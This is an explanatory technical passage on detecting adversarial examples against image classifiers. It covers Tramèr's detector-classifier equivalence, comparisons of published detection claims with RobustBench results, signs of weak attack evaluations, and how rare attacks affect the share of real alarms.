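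The proof works for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, including the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms. It does not cover sticker-like adversarial patches, because researchers usually measure a patch by the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, and that measure does not obey the inequality. In practice, the most important assumption is that $f$ withstands every perturbation within $\varepsilon$. A detector that catches only the output of particular attacks does not meet this assumption.

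Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a differently classified point within $\varepsilon/2$. If an altered image within $\varepsilon$ of the original passes this check, the point halfway between them must have the same label as both, so the label is correct. The detector also rejects clean images that lie too close to a class boundary. The option to reject therefore does little more than roughly double the perturbation size that a defence can withstand.

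### The limit set by computation

Nobody could run the classifier $g$ on real images, because it would have too many neighbours to check. If pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and each may change by up to 4, a CIFAR-10 image has up to $9^{3072}$ (about $10^{2931}$) neighbours. A program would have to search them with gradients, and it could miss the accepted point. The theorem therefore does not give a practical way to turn detectors into classifiers.

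This check on detectors would also be less useful if slow classifiers could easily be more robust than fast ones. Tramèr leaves open whether they can, but gives reasons to doubt it. Adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10's training images, so computing power does not seem to limit its accuracy on new images. He also cites Schmidt and colleagues, who proved for an artificial task that more robust classifiers need more data, however much computation is available. The classifier $g$ uses no more training data than the detector, and uses its extra computation only when classifying an image.

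Results for certified defences, which come with a proof of their robustness, fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr compares a classifier that has 39% certified accuracy at a perturbation distance of 4/255 to a detector that reaches 37% at 8/255. When both distances double, the classifier reaches 33% and the detector 32%.

### Claims that exceed the best classifiers

Because of this link, researchers can compare a claim about detection at ε with the best classifiers at ε/2. To do so they need the share of images on which the whole system is robust. Tramèr uses a cautious estimate:

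$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \ge\ 1-(\text{FPR}+\text{FNR}+\text{classifier error}).$$

FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the share of attacks that the detector misses. An AUC alone is not enough for this estimate. The two detectors in the earlier worked example both have an AUC of 0.84, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the first catches 40% of attacks and the second catches 5%. With a classifier that gets 5% of clean images wrong, the first system would have a robust accuracy of at least 34% at that threshold, while the estimate guarantees nothing for the second.

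Tramèr applied the estimate to 14 published detectors. In 12 cases, the results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, although none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. The 12 include detectors based on kernel density, local intrinsic dimensionality and the Mahalanobis distance. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as if they held for every attack.

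| Detector | Dataset and ε | Robust accuracy implied at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 in Tramèr's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ size 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, $L_2$ size 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ size 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |

Classifiers have improved since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests them with AutoAttack and ranks them by robust accuracy, using a lower figure if somebody has found a stronger attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compares the leaderboard's entries with ordinary networks and notes that the newest entry dates from 2024. The table compares the highest robust accuracies with the detection claims.

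| Task | Best accuracy under attack | Compare with detectors tested at |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 73.7% | 16/255 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 87.3% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 42.7% | 16/255 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 62.1% | 8/255 |

The $L_2$ and ImageNet figures are AutoAttack scores that Bunzel collected, and they may be slightly too high. Both are for networks that use MeanSparse, an operation added after adversarial training. On the first task, a MeanSparse network scored 75.3% under AutoAttack but 73.1% under a stronger attack. RobustBench lists a similar drop for MeanSparse on CIFAR-100, from 44.8% to 42.3%.

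The original Mahalanobis results imply a classifier with at least 81% accuracy against changes of 10/255. Today's best classifier reaches only 73.7%, even against smaller changes of 8/255.

The gap is wider for the graph-based detector from Ben Hmida and colleagues. It caught at least 89% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, with a classifier about 95% accurate. If it did as well against every attack that changes each pixel by up to 0.3, that would imply a classifier with at least 83% accuracy against changes of up to 0.15 (about 38/255). No classifier on the leaderboard is close to that. The detector therefore probably recognises the six tested attacks specifically and would do much worse against an informed attacker.

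### Recent tests with informed attackers

Of four papers on image detectors published in 2025 and 2026, two report tests against informed attackers, both by Vashagh and Razavi-Far. Ben Hmida and colleagues used only attacks on the classifier and measured how well detection transfers between them. Sun and colleagues, whose detector compares images with class averages, also did not aim their attacks at the detector. Four papers are too few to show how common such tests have become.

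Vashagh and Razavi-Far set their verifier's threshold to flag about 5% of clean images. When informed attackers could change each pixel by up to 8/255, the verifier missed 51% to 58% of their successful attacks, depending on the dataset. Under an $L_2$ limit, it missed about 95% on CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset, and 38% on STL-10.

They also attacked four simpler detectors directly. Two used the classifier's output, one used a simplified Mahalanobis distance, and one was trained on activations. All four missed at least 97% of the attacks on every dataset. On house numbers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC was 0.16, meaning it usually rated adversarial images as more normal than clean ones. Goibert and colleagues had measured an AUC of 0.71 for a Mahalanobis detector on the same dataset, using PGD attacks that were not designed to evade it. The two tests used different versions of the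 detector, but Goibert and colleagues used smaller perturbations, which normally make detection harder, so the attacker's knowledge of the detector is the most likely reason for the lower AUC.

The verifier's results are believable because, by Tramèr's comparison, they don't imply a breakthrough in robust classification. On CIFAR-10, the classifier gets 7% of clean images wrong, the detector flags another 5.6%, and 57.2% of attacks get through. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore at least about 30%, and could be roughly ten points higher because the estimate counts some images twice. Tramèr gives about 79% for the best classifier at half that distance.

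By the same measure, the verifier is also not a very strong defence. RobustBench lists an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the verifier's architecture, with 52.5% accuracy at 8/255 and no rejections. The system with the verifier accepts and correctly classifies at least 87% of clean images, slightly more than the ResNet-18's 85.7%, but it does worse than the ResNet-18 under attack by a much larger margin.

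### The weak-connection detector

In the main text of their paper, Goibert and colleagues report no test against an informed attacker. They aimed all three attacks, including the Boundary attack, at the classifier alone.

The Boundary attack cannot stand in for an informed one because it checks only whether the classifier's answer is wrong, not whether the detector would flag the image. The detector's success against it suggests that hidden gradients do not explain the results, but hidden gradients in a detector can only stop attackers who try to follow them, and none of the three attacks did. The Boundary result does show that the detector recognises perturbations found by a different kind of search.

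A convincing test would also have to account for how the detector computes its score. The score depends on the order in which edges enter a graph, and the pairing of births and deaths can change abruptly when two edges swap places in that order. This alone could make a gradient-based attack fail, even if many images could fool the classifier and pass the detector.

### Signs that an attack was too weak

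*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) lists six signs that an attack failed because of a fault in the test. It notes that 13 defences overstated their robustness even though they were published after guidelines for such tests had appeared. A program can check for the signs, which apply to attacks that follow gradients to lower a loss.

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
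| The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | The attack has no direction to follow |
| Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | The gradient is too noisy to be useful |
| An image found along the way fools the model, but the final one does not | The program returns the wrong image |
| The loss still falls noticeably in the last ten steps | The attack stopped too early |
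| The image fools a simplified copy of the model but not the real one | The attack ignores part of the defence |
| The attack fails even without a limit on ε | The search is stuck |

The last sign is conclusive because an attacker with no limit on changes to the image could replace it with a photograph from another class, and so could always cause a wrong answer. The third is common, since Pintor and colleagues found the fault behind it in the PGD implementations of the four most widely used attack libraries.

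The fifth sign matters most for detectors. When researchers attack only the classifier, they are attacking a simplified copy of the real model, which is the classifier together with its detector. Every adversarial image that the detector catches in such a test shows this sign, because it fools the classifier but not the full model. A high detection rate may therefore mean only that the attack was not designed to avoid detection.

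Another check is to compare white-box attacks with black-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attack works better, something is wrong with the white-box one. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a program for testing robustness, makes this comparison in its preliminary checks, with a threshold gap of 0.15.

For some entries on the RobustBench leaderboard, a second attack showed that the first had overestimated robustness. One network's accuracy was 71.3% under AutoAttack but fell to 64.2% when the evaluation added adversarial examples made on the network it was based on. According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, the maintainers invite outside researchers to submit attacks designed for particular defences, especially where AutoAttack may have overestimated robustness.

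A test that shows none of these signs can still be too weak. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of error but cannot prove that a program is error-free.

### When attacks are rare

A detector can also disappoint when nobody tries to evade it, because real attacks may be rare. Suppose it catches 90% of attacks, flags 5% of clean inputs, and one input in 1,000 is an attack. The share of alarms that are real is

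$$\frac{0.001\times0.90}{0.001\times0.90+0.999\times0.05}\approx0.018 .$$

Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are attacks, and the detector catches 900 of them. It also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 clean inputs, so only about 1.8% of its 50,850 alarms are real.

Researchers usually test detectors on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. In such a test, about 95% of this detector's alarms would be real. The AUC would be the same in both settings because it does not depend on how common attacks are.

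Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the remaining attacks. If the detector caught every attack but still flagged 5% of clean inputs, about 2% of alarms would be real. If it still caught 90% of attacks but flagged only 1% of clean inputs, 8.3% of alarms would be real. At that 90% catch rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real.

Few published tests could confirm a false-alarm rate that low. If a detector flags none of 3,000 clean images, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.1%. The rate may also rise in use, when the detector is run on clean images from new cameras or unfamiliar places.

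### Where an imperfect detector helps

A detector can be useful even when few of its alarms are real, if the alarms are easy to handle. Automatically rejecting every flagged input would turn away one legitimate user in 20. Alternatively, a person could review the flagged inputs. The 50,850 alarms in the example include 900 attacks and would take about 141 hours to review at ten seconds each. A reviewer who spent the same time on randomly chosen inputs would find about 51 attacks.

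A reviewer who labels a flagged photograph will usually correct the network's mistake, even without recognising the attack, because a small perturbation leaves the image looking much the same to a person. Human review works only where there is time for it, which rules out a car's braking system.

Another option is to send flagged images to a classifier that resists attacks but is less accurate on clean images. Bunzel gives 99.5% as the best clean accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 93.7% for the most robust one on RobustBench. Using the robust classifier for every image would therefore lower clean accuracy by almost 6 percentage points. Using it only for the 5% of clean images that the detector flags would lower accuracy by about 0.3 points, assuming those images are no harder than average. Attackers who ignored the detector would face the robust classifier 90% of the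 time, but informed attackers could often avoid it.

Operators can also count alarms over time, which makes even a weak detector useful. Suppose an attacker submits 200 altered images from one account while searching for one that works, and the detector flags 40% of them, or about 80. An honest user who submits 200 images would cause about 10 alarms, and very rarely more than 20, if false alarms are independent. A user with a damaged camera could cause many more, so the operator should investigate before blocking an account.

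Counting alarms makes an attack harder only if the attacker has to learn by submitting images. An attacker with copies of both the classifier and the detector can search in private and submit a single image that passes.
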